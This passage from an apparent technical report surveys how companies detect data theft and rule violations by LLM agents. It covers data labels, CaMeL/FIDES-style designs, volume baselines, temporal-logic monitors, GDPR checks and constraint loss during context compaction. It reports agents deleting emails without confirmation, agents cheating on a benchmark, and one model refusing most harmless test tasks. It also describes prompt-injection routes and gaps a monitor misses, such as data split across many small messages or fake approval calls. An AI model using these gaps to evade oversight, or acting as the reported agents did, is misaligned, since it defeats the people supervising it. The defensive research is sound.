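A canary is a marker value that a company plants in its data and that no legitimate task should send to an outsider. Suppose 1% of the support company's customer records belong to invented people. These people never write tickets, so an agent answering tickets has little reason to open their records. A search that returns 400 random records will include at least one invented customer with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. If that customer's phone number then appears in an email to a stranger, someone should review the run immediately. Canaries would not detect the theft of a single chosen record. They would also appear in a manager's legitimate export, so the check has to consider the recipient too.

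Canaries can also be hidden inside documents. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing this. One marks an existing document with invisible changes to its characters, such as unusual kinds of space. The other uses a small language model to write a decoy document whose word choices encode an identifier, then adds the invisible marks as well. The researchers wanted AI services to recognise stolen or carelessly uploaded documents before a model reads them, but a filter on an agent's outgoing messages could look for the same marks.

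Both kinds of document kept their identifiers in every test of ordinary handling and routine clean-up. After the researchers deliberately tried to remove the marks, they could still recover 97% of the identifiers from the decoys, but the invisible marks alone were no longer reliable. The layers have to be compatible, since one bad combination reduced recovery from 97% to zero. The filter produced no false positives because it verifies each identifier cryptographically, a check that ordinary text has practically no chance of passing.

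Raz and colleagues report a low error rate, but agents routinely rewrite text, and a summary would probably lose both kinds of mark even if no one tried to remove them, because it contains new characters and words. A company can add a classifier that looks for sensitive meaning, though Raz and colleagues point out that specialist language can escape such classifiers and that broad rules produce expensive false alarms. It can also put its canaries in fields that a thief needs intact, such as phone numbers. A planted number is more likely to survive a summary than a mark in the surrounding prose, unless the agent encodes it.

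### Data labels and the permitted reader

Labels avoid the problem of rewording because they do not depend on the words. When a tool returns a record, software attaches a label that lists who may read it. Anything the agent produces from that record inherits the label. If text *z* draws on sources *x* and *y*, and *R* stands for the set of permitted readers, then

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

Data combined from two sources may be read only by people who may read both. A transfer of data *z* to a set of recipients *D* is allowed only if every recipient is in *R*(*z*), the set of people permitted to read *z* (*D* ⊆ *R*(*z*)).

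At the support company, customers 17 and 18 may each read only their own record, while the staff may read both. A draft that draws on both records may therefore go only to the staff.

| What the email draws on | Permitted readers | Sent to customer 17 | Sent to a manager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening hours | Anyone | Passes | Passes |
| Customer 17's record | Customer 17 and staff | Passes | Passes |
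| Records of customers 17 and 18 | Staff | Blocked | Passes |
| A search that returned 400 records | Staff | Blocked | Passes |

The check in the last row resolves the difficult case from the previous section, in which the attacker had a customer account and the address was in the company's directory. The result is the same whether the agent copies the 400 records, translates them or reduces them to one paragraph, and the check doesn't require detecting a prompt injection in the ticket.

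This rule comes from information-flow control, an older field of computer security. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES has a second type of label, for trust. Data derived from any untrusted source counts as untrusted, and an agent may take a consequential action only if it decided to do so without reading untrusted data. Costa and colleagues note that the reader rule cannot by itself prevent a prompt injection, but it limits the damage, because the hijacked agent still can't send data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

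FIDES, like Agent-Sentry, trusts whoever gives the agent its task, so the support company would again have to label the ticket as untrusted. If the agent then reads the ticket directly, the trust rule blocks every consequential action that follows, even a legitimate refund.

### How labels spread

Software cannot tell exactly which parts of its input a language model used, so the safe assumption is that each output depends on everything the model has read. Each new document can therefore only shrink the set of permitted readers. Once the support agent has read 400 records, even its next email about opening hours is labelled "staff only" and cannot be sent to the customer who asked.

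FIDES limits this by keeping data away from the model that makes the plan, as does CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues. Both build on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. The result of a tool call goes into a variable, and the planning model sees only the variable's name. If the contents need summarising, a second model does it in isolation, with no tools to misuse. The planner can then send the summary without having read it. In the support company, the planner could ask the isolated model to write a reply from customer 17's record alone. The reply would then carry only that record's label, not those of everything else in the run.

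The two systems differ in when they make the plan. In CaMeL, the planning model writes a complete program from the user's request before it sees any results. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the sources of every value, and checks the security policy before each tool call. The FIDES planner works one step at a time and may read a variable's contents if it can't continue without them, but doing so can restrict its later actions. FIDES can also limit the isolated model to answering yes or no. A hostile email can still influence that answer, but it is hard to convey an instruction in one bit.

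### What labels cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its policy checks were off and none when they were on. A basic agent with the same labels and checks also stopped every attack, so hiding data in variables mainly helps the agent complete more tasks under the rules. The table shows the share of tasks each version completed without attacks. The bottom row weights the environments by their number of tasks.

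| Environment | Tasks | No defence | Basic agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 40 | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 21 | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| All | 97 | 82% | 41% | 52% |

A loss of 30 percentage points is large, but many of the failures were unavoidable under the rules. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust rule forbids. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the names of variables, a mistake that better models make less often. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES with GPT-4o completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same checks. That is the unweighted average of the four environments. Weighted by number of tasks, as in the table,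 the lead is 11 points. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, they report an average lead of 16 points.

The perfect security score was measured with labels the researchers added themselves, because AgentDojo has none. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the suite's attacks used it. This tests the mechanism cleanly, but a company has no such list of where attacks will appear. If someone there wrongly labels a field as trusted or as readable by everyone, the check will let through data it should have stopped. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists FIDES as an unreviewed preprint and CaMeL as peer-reviewed.

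Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that systems of this kind, including CaMeL and FIDES, lose up to 30% in task performance on the same suite. They add that the usual comparison is unfair because it counts a task as failed when the protected agent would need a person's approval, but lets the unprotected agent act freely, which few companies would permit.

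Newer models complete more tasks under CaMeL than older ones did, but it still lowers their performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's designers, tested it with five models on 112 industrial tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to describe the format of every tool's results, because a planner that writes its program in advance cannot look at a result and adapt. They ran CaMeL without any security policies, so these drops reflect the separation of plans from data, and a rule about permitted readers would lower completion further.

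### Labels lost between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues mainly examined whether CaMeL still protects a company that divides work among several agents. For example, one support agent might read the database, a second send email, and a third coordinate them. CaMeL treats the database results as untrusted while the coordinator handles them. But when the coordinator includes them in its request to the email agent, the email agent treats the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. Text from the database can then change what the email agent does, even though each agent followed the rules. The researchers demonstrated this with a summary of job applicants, which the last agent also sent to an outside address. They also argue formally that any hierarchy of such agents has this weakness if it includes at least one untrusted tool and the agents are flexible enough to pass results along.

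Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request one channel for instructions and another for anything that came from a tool, with its labels attached. The interpreter refuses a request that mixes them. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each model. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. In the industrial tasks, the second channel lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

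Results varied widely between models. More than a third of the attacks succeeded against the undefended GPT-4.1, but none did against the undefended GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may be due more to the suite's fixed attacks than to the model's resistance, since attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model tested. Claude Fable 5 was hard to assess because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps having recognised the suite as a security test.

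### Asking for fewer approvals

A person can approve a transfer that the labels would block, but each request takes some of that person's attention. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, an agent based on FIDES, to reduce the number of requests. It has access to the labels and rules when it plans, and it must justify opening a variable. It can also ask a person to vouch for a document once instead of approving every action that follows, so an email listing ten tasks requires one decision instead of ten.

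With OpenAI's o4-mini, FIDES completed 75.7% of the AgentDojo tasks and needed 36.8 approvals across them, averaged over five runs. PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% and needed 19.2 approvals. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. The researchers assumed that people would make the right decision on each approval request, which is optimistic given the permission-prompt results in the previous section.

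PRUDENTIA's shortcut also helps less with data transfers than with other actions. A person can vouch that a document is trustworthy, but cannot use the same request to allow more people to read it. Kolluri and colleagues left that out deliberately, because whether private information may go to someone usually depends on the situation. The support company would therefore still need a decision for each exceptional transfer.

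Some messages leak information without containing any labelled data. If the agent sends one standard reply to customers with overdue accounts and another to everyone else, the choice of reply reveals whether an account is overdue. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not stop such indirect flows or leaks through timing. Blocking them would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read something secret. Each message usually leaks little, so a thief would need a great many messages to steal 400 records.

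### Comparing a transfer with the agent's past

A behavioural baseline can notice that quantity without knowing what any message means. It is a description of the agent's normal behaviour, such as which services it contacts, how much it sends to each, and in what order it uses its tools. Such a baseline has to tolerate odd days in its own history. Suppose the support agent emails a courier company about late parcels. Over nine days it sends the following amounts, in kilobytes:

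41, 38, 44, 40, 400, 43, 39, 45, 42

The 400 kilobytes are legitimate, because the courier changed systems that day and needed a list of all open orders. On the tenth day the agent sends 90 kilobytes. That one unusual day has raised the mean of the nine earlier days to 81 kilobytes and their standard deviation to about 120, so 90 looks ordinary and the baseline is nearly useless.

The median, the middle value after sorting, is 42. The distances from it are 1, 4, 2, 2, 358, 1, 3, 3 and 0, and the middle one of these, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 2. A common score for a new value *x* is

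*M* = 0.6745 · (*x* − median) / MAD

The constant makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. For 90 kilobytes, *M* = 0.6745 · 48 / 2, or about 16. With the common threshold of 3.5, anything above about 52 kilobytes triggers an alarm. Nine days are too few for a threshold that tight, and a real baseline would need several weeks of data and probably separate figures for weekends. The MAD also needs a minimum value, because it would be zero if more than half the days were identical.

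Suppose an attacker has taken over an account at the courier and wants the 400 customer records, each about one kilobyte long. The company already limits each email to 10 kilobytes, but the agent sends 100 emails with four records in each, and they all pass. A limit below four kilobytes would catch them but would also stop longer legitimate messages. However, the day's total for the courier rises from about 42 to about 442 kilobytes, which gives a score of 135. The company needs both checks, because a limit per message catches one large transfer immediately and a total per destination catches the same data sent in pieces. The total must include every tool that can reach the destination.

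The legitimate transfer of open orders would have scored 121, so volume alone doesn't distinguish it from the theft. This is often true of new but legitimate work. Someone who knows about the courier's new system can dismiss the alarm in seconds if the alert includes the destination, the total and the task that started the run. Transfers to a destination with no history are harder to judge because there is no median to compare them with. The company can give each new destination a small fixed allowance, and set another for all new destinations combined so that an attacker can't simply use more addresses. Attackers can also raise the volume slowly. The median is resistant to unusual days only while they are a minority, so the company should keep an older reference period that recent traffic cannot change.

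### Learning the normal order of actions

A baseline includes more than volume. In *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, Vissers describes a commercial product from the security company Blue41 that builds a profile of each agent from its data sources, tools and users, then reports unfamiliar tool calls, changed workflows and unusual transfers. He makes a convincing case for watching behaviour, because Blue41 found that an outsider could redirect messages in an email assistant with ordinary-looking text that a filter would have classified as safe. But he gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the product.

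Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, report figures for a system whose baseline covers the order and meaning of tool calls. The system reads tool calls and results from a gateway, so it needs no access to the agent's instructions or reasoning. It learns from normal runs which tools come early and which come late, and splits each run into short units. For a hospital agent, one unit might be looking up a symptom, choosing a department and fetching its checklist. A language model then summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that knee pain and arm pain both lead to orthopaedics. The system flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions.

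The researchers built two agents, one for a clinic and one for company purchasing, and collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs from each. Half of the abnormal runs used a malicious, unfamiliar sequence of tools, and the other half used a familiar sequence with something wrong in it, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The table shows how well the two best models judged runs, first on their own and then within TraceAegis. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and accuracy, which imply about 300 normal runs in each test.

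| Agent and model | Detection, model alone | Detection, TraceAegis | False alarms, model alone | False alarms, TraceAegis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 96.3% | 5% | 3% |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7% | 97.0% | 2% | 8% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 93.3% | 4% | 7% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49.0% | 93.3% | 2% | 6% |

The baseline helped most when every step looked familiar. Among the purchasing runs with a familiar sequence, GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of 150 by itself and 130 with TraceAegis. When runs weren't split into units, the same model's detection rate on the clinic runs fell from 97.0% to 57.7%. In three of the four rows, however, the higher detection rate came with more false alarms. Even a 3% false alarm rate is high when attacks are rare, and a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, had a rate of about 36% on the clinic agent.

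Liu and colleagues also tested the system at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. It detected 132 of the 140 runs in which the team had changed the order or content of the steps. The attacks ran in a sandbox and the paper reports no false-alarm rate for this test, so the result is better evidence about realistic attacks than about everyday use. The two test agents also follow fairly fixed workflows, and a general assistant whose users bring new tasks every day would probably produce many more unfamiliar sequences. Snowflake's detector had the same difficulty with legitimate development work.

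Two design choices in TraceAegis could make data theft harder to detect. Later runs can add relations between tools but never remove them, so an attack hidden among the training runs may continue to count as normal behaviour until someone rebuilds the baseline from clean traces. When TraceAegis compares conditions, one similar item is enough for a match and extra items are allowed. This should reduce false alarms when patients describe the same problem differently, but an email to one familiar and one unfamiliar recipient might pass. Recipients and volumes therefore need separate, exact checks.

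### Limits on destinations

A firewall or proxy can refuse connections to any host not on an approved list, regardless of what the agent is sending or has sent before. This works even if the agent has encrypted the data or reworded every record. Refused connections also help with detection, because an agent that normally contacts three services has little reason to try a fourth. The trace may show which document or tool result came just before the attempt.

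A list of permitted hosts is too coarse to control many transfers. The support agent sends all its email through one permitted mail provider, so the firewall can't distinguish a message to a manager from a message to a thief. The company also needs a list of permitted recipients inside the email tool, but the attacker with a customer account is on that list. Large file-hosting services have the same weakness because honest users and thieves use the same hosts. Raz and colleagues add that people can avoid such controls with compromised accounts, personal devices or encrypted channels, though they don't measure how often this happens.

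Links can also leak data, because a web address can contain data that reaches the website's owner when someone's software opens the link. Under the policies in the FIDES test, an agent that had read untrusted text could still post certain Slack messages, but only if they contained no web addresses and all the readers were permitted to see the data.

Transfers to new suppliers and customers will also hit the limit. A company can hold the first transfer to each new destination until a person reviews it, and permit the destination only for the task that needs it, with an expiry date. Without expiry dates, the list of permitted destinations keeps growing, and the agent can send data to every address on it until another check blocks the transfer. Totals per destination are most useful for these permitted addresses, as the courier example showed.

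## How are violations spread over several actions detected?

Some violations consist of steps that are each permitted. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a banking agent that contain the same three calls: reading the inbox, looking up past transactions and sending money. In the proper run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the account number that the agent pays also appears in the transaction history. In the improper run, the inbox contains a prompt injection asking for a payment, and the account number appears only in that email.

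A guardrail that receives only the last call, a payment, has just an account number and an amount to check, and both could be ordinary. The payment can still be improper because of where the account number came from, so the check also needs the results of the earlier calls.

### Rules about earlier events

A temporal rule states what must happen before an action, and sometimes how recently. For example, the support company's reviewer drafted a rule that holds outgoing email after the agent has read many records. A programmer can write such a rule as ordinary code, but must then rewrite it for each application, and an auditor must read the code to learn what the rule requires. Kekatos and colleagues instead use metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events.

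One of their rules says that an agent may carry out a destructive action on an object only after an approval for that object. As a formula:

□ ∀*o* . (destructive(*o*) → ◆ approved(*o*))

The square means "at every point in the run", ∀*o* means "for every object *o*", the arrow means "requires", and the filled diamond means "at some point up to now". The variable ties the approval to the object the agent destroys, so if a manager approves deleting draft 5, the agent may delete draft 5 but not draft 6.

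A monitoring program reads the events in order and looks for a violation of the rule, which is a destructive action on an object *o* with no earlier approval for *o*. It only has to store which objects have approvals, so it doesn't need to reread the run at each step. In tests, the existing monitor MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second in 14 megabytes of memory or less, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle.

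The word "metric" refers to time limits. The rule

□ ∀*o* . (export(*o*) → ◆[0,24] consent(*o*))

allows an export only if the person consented within the past 24 hours. On a log that the researchers wrote themselves, MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent, flagged one after 48 hours, and allowed another once the person had renewed the consent. This shows that the language can express the rule, but not how often such a rule would catch anything in practice.

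A monitor can apply such rules while the agent works. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which adds each proposed tool call to the trace so far and checks whether the result still satisfies the rules. If a rule requires the user to log in first and no login has occurred, Agent-C detects the violation before the call runs and reports it to the model, which can then propose a different call.

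### Five general rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested their rules on stored runs, not on a live agent. They used undefended GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection suite used to test FIDES. They also used STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one.

Each of the five rules requires earlier approval for one type of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. A program assigned each tool to a type by looking for keywords in its name, then passed the resulting events to an unmodified copy of MonPoly.

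| Recorded runs | Number of runs | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC attacks | 483 | 71.8% |

Two other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks, so an error in MonPoly is unlikely to explain the result. STAC contains no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. The AgentDojo rate comes from only 123 runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 22% to 38%.

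The rules performed very differently across environments. In banking they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because paying money is both what the attacker wants and what the customer asked for. In travel they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, it fired only at that call, which is early enough for a guardrail to hold the call but too late for a person who reads the trace afterwards to intervene. As with any replay, the results don't show whether holding the call would have stopped the attack.

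Sorting tools by keyword caused some of the errors. The researchers had listed "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, but those letters also occur in "Slack". Inviting someone to a Slack workspace therefore counted as an approval and suppressed every later rule in the run. Fixing this and a similar mistake with tools that only read data raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. Labeling 54 tools by hand instead of by keyword raised detection further, to 79.9%, but also raised false alarms to 43.9%.

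The monitor also counted an approval whenever the agent called a tool whose name contained a word such as "confirm" or "verify". In one STAC attack, the agent called a confirmation tool and then deleted something, and the rule raised no alert. Such a call doesn't show that a person agreed, so a company should accept approvals only from a source that the agent cannot operate.

### Tying a payment to a known payee

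Kekatos and colleagues then replaced the general rule about payments with one that uses the run's history:

□ ∀*p* . (transfer(*p*) → ◆ known_payee(*p*))

A payee *p* counts as known if the account number appeared earlier in a sender or recipient field of the account data. An account number in the body of an email does not count. A similar rule for office work allows an email only to an address that appeared earlier in a field such as a contact entry or a list of meeting participants.

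| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmless runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking: any unapproved payment | 79.2% | 44.0% | 25 |
| Banking: payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 25 |
| Office: any unapproved sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% | 46 |
| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% | 46 |

The improvement in banking is only five runs, from 11 false alarms to six. A larger comparison of 700 harmless banking runs from many models is more reliable. The payee rule removed 75 false alarms there, or about 11 percentage points, so the 20-point drop for GPT-4o is probably larger than a company should expect. The payee rule could not have added any alarms, because it can only flag payments that the general rule also flags.

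The remaining alarms are a practical problem because new suppliers are also unknown payees. With a false-alarm rate of 24%, the rule could serve as the first stage of a review, but it should not block payments by itself. It would also allow payments to a fraudster who had once received a legitimate payment. Kekatos and colleagues found that an attacker can defeat the check by planting a false entry in the history.

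### Why the general rules ignored history

The general rules performed like a list of risky tool names because the recorded runs contained almost no approvals. Kekatos and colleagues found none in 6,899 AgentDojo runs, six in the 483 STAC attacks, and two in R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. If approved(*o*) is never true, the condition "destructive and not approved earlier" means the same as "destructive", so the monitor flags every deletion, whether or not somebody wanted it.

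The three collections also record only the order of the calls, not their real times, so the researchers couldn't test rules with time limits.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| User confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Timestamps | None | None | None |
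| State before and after | None | None | None |
| Whether the action can be undone | None | None | None |

Better record-keeping alone would not have helped with AgentDojo, because its user sends one message and then leaves the agent to work, with no chance to approve a proposed action. STAC's users send 2.6 messages on average, but they give permission before the harmful step in only three of the 483 attacks.

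For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in shops and airlines. The agent is instructed to ask for confirmation before changing a booking or an order, and users send about seven messages per run. In 52.5% of the runs, a user gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. The runs contain no labelled attacks, so they cannot be used to measure a detection rate. A test set that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would be much more informative than either.

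Even then, a monitor would have to find the approvals. In τ-bench they are sentences in the user's messages, and none of its 26 tools records them. About 89% of the runs include a change, and a search for explicit permission found none in roughly four in ten of those. In some of these runs the agent may have broken the rule, while in others the user may have agreed in words that the search missed. A strict temporal rule would flag both kinds of run.

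### A trace with twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event. The table shows how they might look when the support agent pays a refund.

| Field | Example | What a rule can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `timestamp` | 3 March, 14:05 | Whether an approval is still recent |
| `actor` | Support agent | Who acted |
| `tool` | `pay_refund` | Which function ran |
| `action` | Payment | Which general rules apply |
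| `object` | Order 882 | Whether the approval covers this order |
| `recipient` | Customer 17's account | Whether the payee is known |
| `source` | Customer database | Where the account number came from |
| `approval_id` | Manager's approval 31 | Whether somebody approved the refund |
| `session_id` | Run 5,104 | Whether an earlier event belongs to this run |
| `state_before` | Order paid | Whether a refund is possible |
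| `state_after` | Order refunded | Whether a second refund would be a duplicate |
| `trust_domain` | Company records | Whether an outsider could have written the source |

Ordinary OpenTelemetry spans with content recording switched on already cover several of these fields. The approval and the source are the important additions.

Kekatos and colleagues argue that these fields add little overhead because the harness has all of them when the agent calls a tool. That seems optimistic for two of the fields. The state after an action does not exist until the action has run, so a guardrail can use it only to judge later calls. The source is hard to record because, as with data labels, software cannot tell which text the model used. The schema also has no field for an amount, although the researchers recommend tying each approval to an exact payee and amount. A company would have to store the amount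 with the approval or add a field.

### Checking data-protection rules

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a monitor that checks an agent's trace against four principles of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation. The company first declares the purposes for which its agent may use personal data and the kinds of data each purpose requires. The monitor then labels every event in the trace with the data it carries and the purposes it serves.

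Let *D* be the set of declared purposes. For an event *e*, let *P*(*e*) be its purposes and *C*(*e*) the categories of data it carries, and let *N*(*p*) be the categories necessary for purpose *p*. Purpose limitation and data minimisation then require

*P*(*e*) ⊆ *D*

*C*(*e*) ⊆ the union of *N*(*p*) over all *p* in *P*(*e*)

The second rule applies to tool calls. Suppose support work requires only an email address and an order number. A refund call that also includes the customer's date of birth breaks the minimisation rule, and a call that sends the email address to an undeclared analytics service breaks the purpose rule. The formulas for these two rules need only the current call and its labels, although Kahani and colleagues describe all four principles as depending on earlier events.

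Checking the rules on consent and erasure requires the history of earlier events. The agent may send a marketing email only after the customer has consented to marketing, and it may no longer disclose the customer's details after a request for erasure. C-Trace accepts consent only from the application's own opt-in system, so it doesn't treat a customer's message saying "I already agreed yesterday" as consent.

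The researchers tested C-Trace on agents for a shop, an airline, a medical service and a bank. All four used gpt-4o-mini, a small older model, and followed requests without refusing, so that the test measured the monitor rather than the model's caution. The test included 1,600 attack dialogues and 400 harmless ones, half of which contained personal details that might confuse a filter.

With perfect labels, C-Trace stopped every violation and raised no false alarms. This mainly confirms that the program implements its own rules correctly. Microsoft's Presidio, which checks each message separately for personal data, let through 98% of the consent violations in the shop, because an email address looks the same whether or not its owner has agreed to receive advertising.

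How well C-Trace works in practice depends on its data labels. With 10% of the labels randomly removed, it missed up to 12% of the violations, depending on the agent and the rule. With half removed, it missed up to 60%. When wrong labels were added at a 10% rate, it raised false alarms on up to 16% of harmless dialogues. Real errors may be worse than random ones, because a classifier that fails on a certain phrasing will probably fail on it every time, and an attacker can learn to use that phrasing.

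Writing a legal principle as a formula also means choosing one interpretation of it. A separate language model given the text of the GDPR instead of the formulas agreed with 88% of the sampled violations overall but only 71% of those about consent. Lawyers might disagree about the same cases. The purpose labels can also miss violations, because the policy assigns each tool to a purpose in advance. An advertisement sent through the shop's customer-notification tool might count as support unless the request mentioned marketing.

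### How long runs lose constraints

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a run approaches that limit, the harness usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the older text and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that ordinary traces record the calls on either side of a compaction but not what the summary left out. If the summary left out "don't delete anything until I confirm", every later deletion may look like normal progress on the task.

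Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested almost exactly this case. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user agreed. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent only a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the compaction summary had left out the instruction to wait.

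The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. Across a larger set of tests, the summarising methods kept 17% of users' constraints on average, but results ranged from 0% for keeping only the latest messages to 98% for GPT-5.4-mini in its best setting. Many of the test conversations combined separate ones, which may have made a single instruction easier to lose.

Results from real sessions are more favourable. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 coding sessions between people and agents and found that 81% of 269 constraints survived the next compaction. But the instructions that matter most for guardrails were lost more often. Summaries dropped 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of the requirements for what to build. An agent can often recover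 the build requirements from its own files, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each summary builds on the previous one. In tests on a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, an average of 0.9 rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5. The agents started cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules do not explain when the cheating began.

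A company can keep the constraints outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any constraints to a separate list and attach that list to each new summary. This method kept over 90% of the constraints in all three test settings. But an agent can still violate a constraint that is in its input. In the inbox test, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even when the user repeated the instruction after compaction. A temporal rule in the harness that holds every deletion until it finds an approval does not depend on what remains in the agent's context. The rule needs its own copy of the history, because the instruction is also missing for a guardrail that reads only the agent's shortened context.

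### Approvals that outlast their purpose

An approval can also stay valid for too long. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) shows how an agent can carry out one approved action several times. For example, a manager approves a refund, the agent sends the payment, and the harness crashes before recording the result. After restarting, the agent finds the refund approved but not recorded as paid, so it requests a new permission token and sends the payment again. The customer receives two refunds even though each token works only once.

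The formula for destructive actions has the same weakness, since one approval in the past satisfies it forever. For each approval *k*, the monitor should also require

number of times executed(*k*) ≤ number of times allowed(*k*)

The system that issues permissions must store both numbers where neither a restart nor a new plan can reset them. Xu and colleagues found that such a durable record prevented duplicate permissions in their tests. Preventing duplicate effects also required the receiving service to recognise and ignore repeated requests.

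Agents can also store an approval too broadly. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) finds that when production agents store a user's decision as a permission, they differ in how much they keep of what the user saw. If the support company's harness stored "refunds approved" after a manager had approved £20 for customer 17, it would also allow a later £2,000 refund to someone else. The stored approval should include the recipient, the amount and an expiry time.

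Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping approvals and their execution counts in a store that the agent can't change. Their harness also logs a record whenever information moves, for example when it compacts the context, saves a memory, passes work to another agent or undoes earlier steps. Each record lists the inputs, the outputs and any constraints that were lost.

The test used 240 constructed runs, half of them harmless. Each of the other 120 contained one of six kinds of fault, including lost constraints and approvals reused after the harness had undone some steps.

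| Record used | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty step correctly identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| New records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| New records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The spans caused false alarms because they contained no lasting record of approvals, so legitimate privileged actions looked unauthorised. The fixed checks missed cases where a summary had lost a constraint through paraphrase, because recognising these requires a model. The researchers designed both the records and the faults, so detection rates are likely to be lower for faults they did not anticipate. They also tested each kind of fault in only 20 runs. But the fixed checks and logging typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond per record, so a company could try them without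 adding much delay.

Some violations are omissions, such as paying a refund without updating the customer's account. Shah and Kathrotia cite a coding-safety benchmark in which omissions outnumbered forbidden actions and existing models found at most 49% of the unfulfilled duties. A monitor can detect an omission only if the trace still contains the duty and either the rule sets a deadline or the run has ended.

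### Violations that require a judgement of meaning

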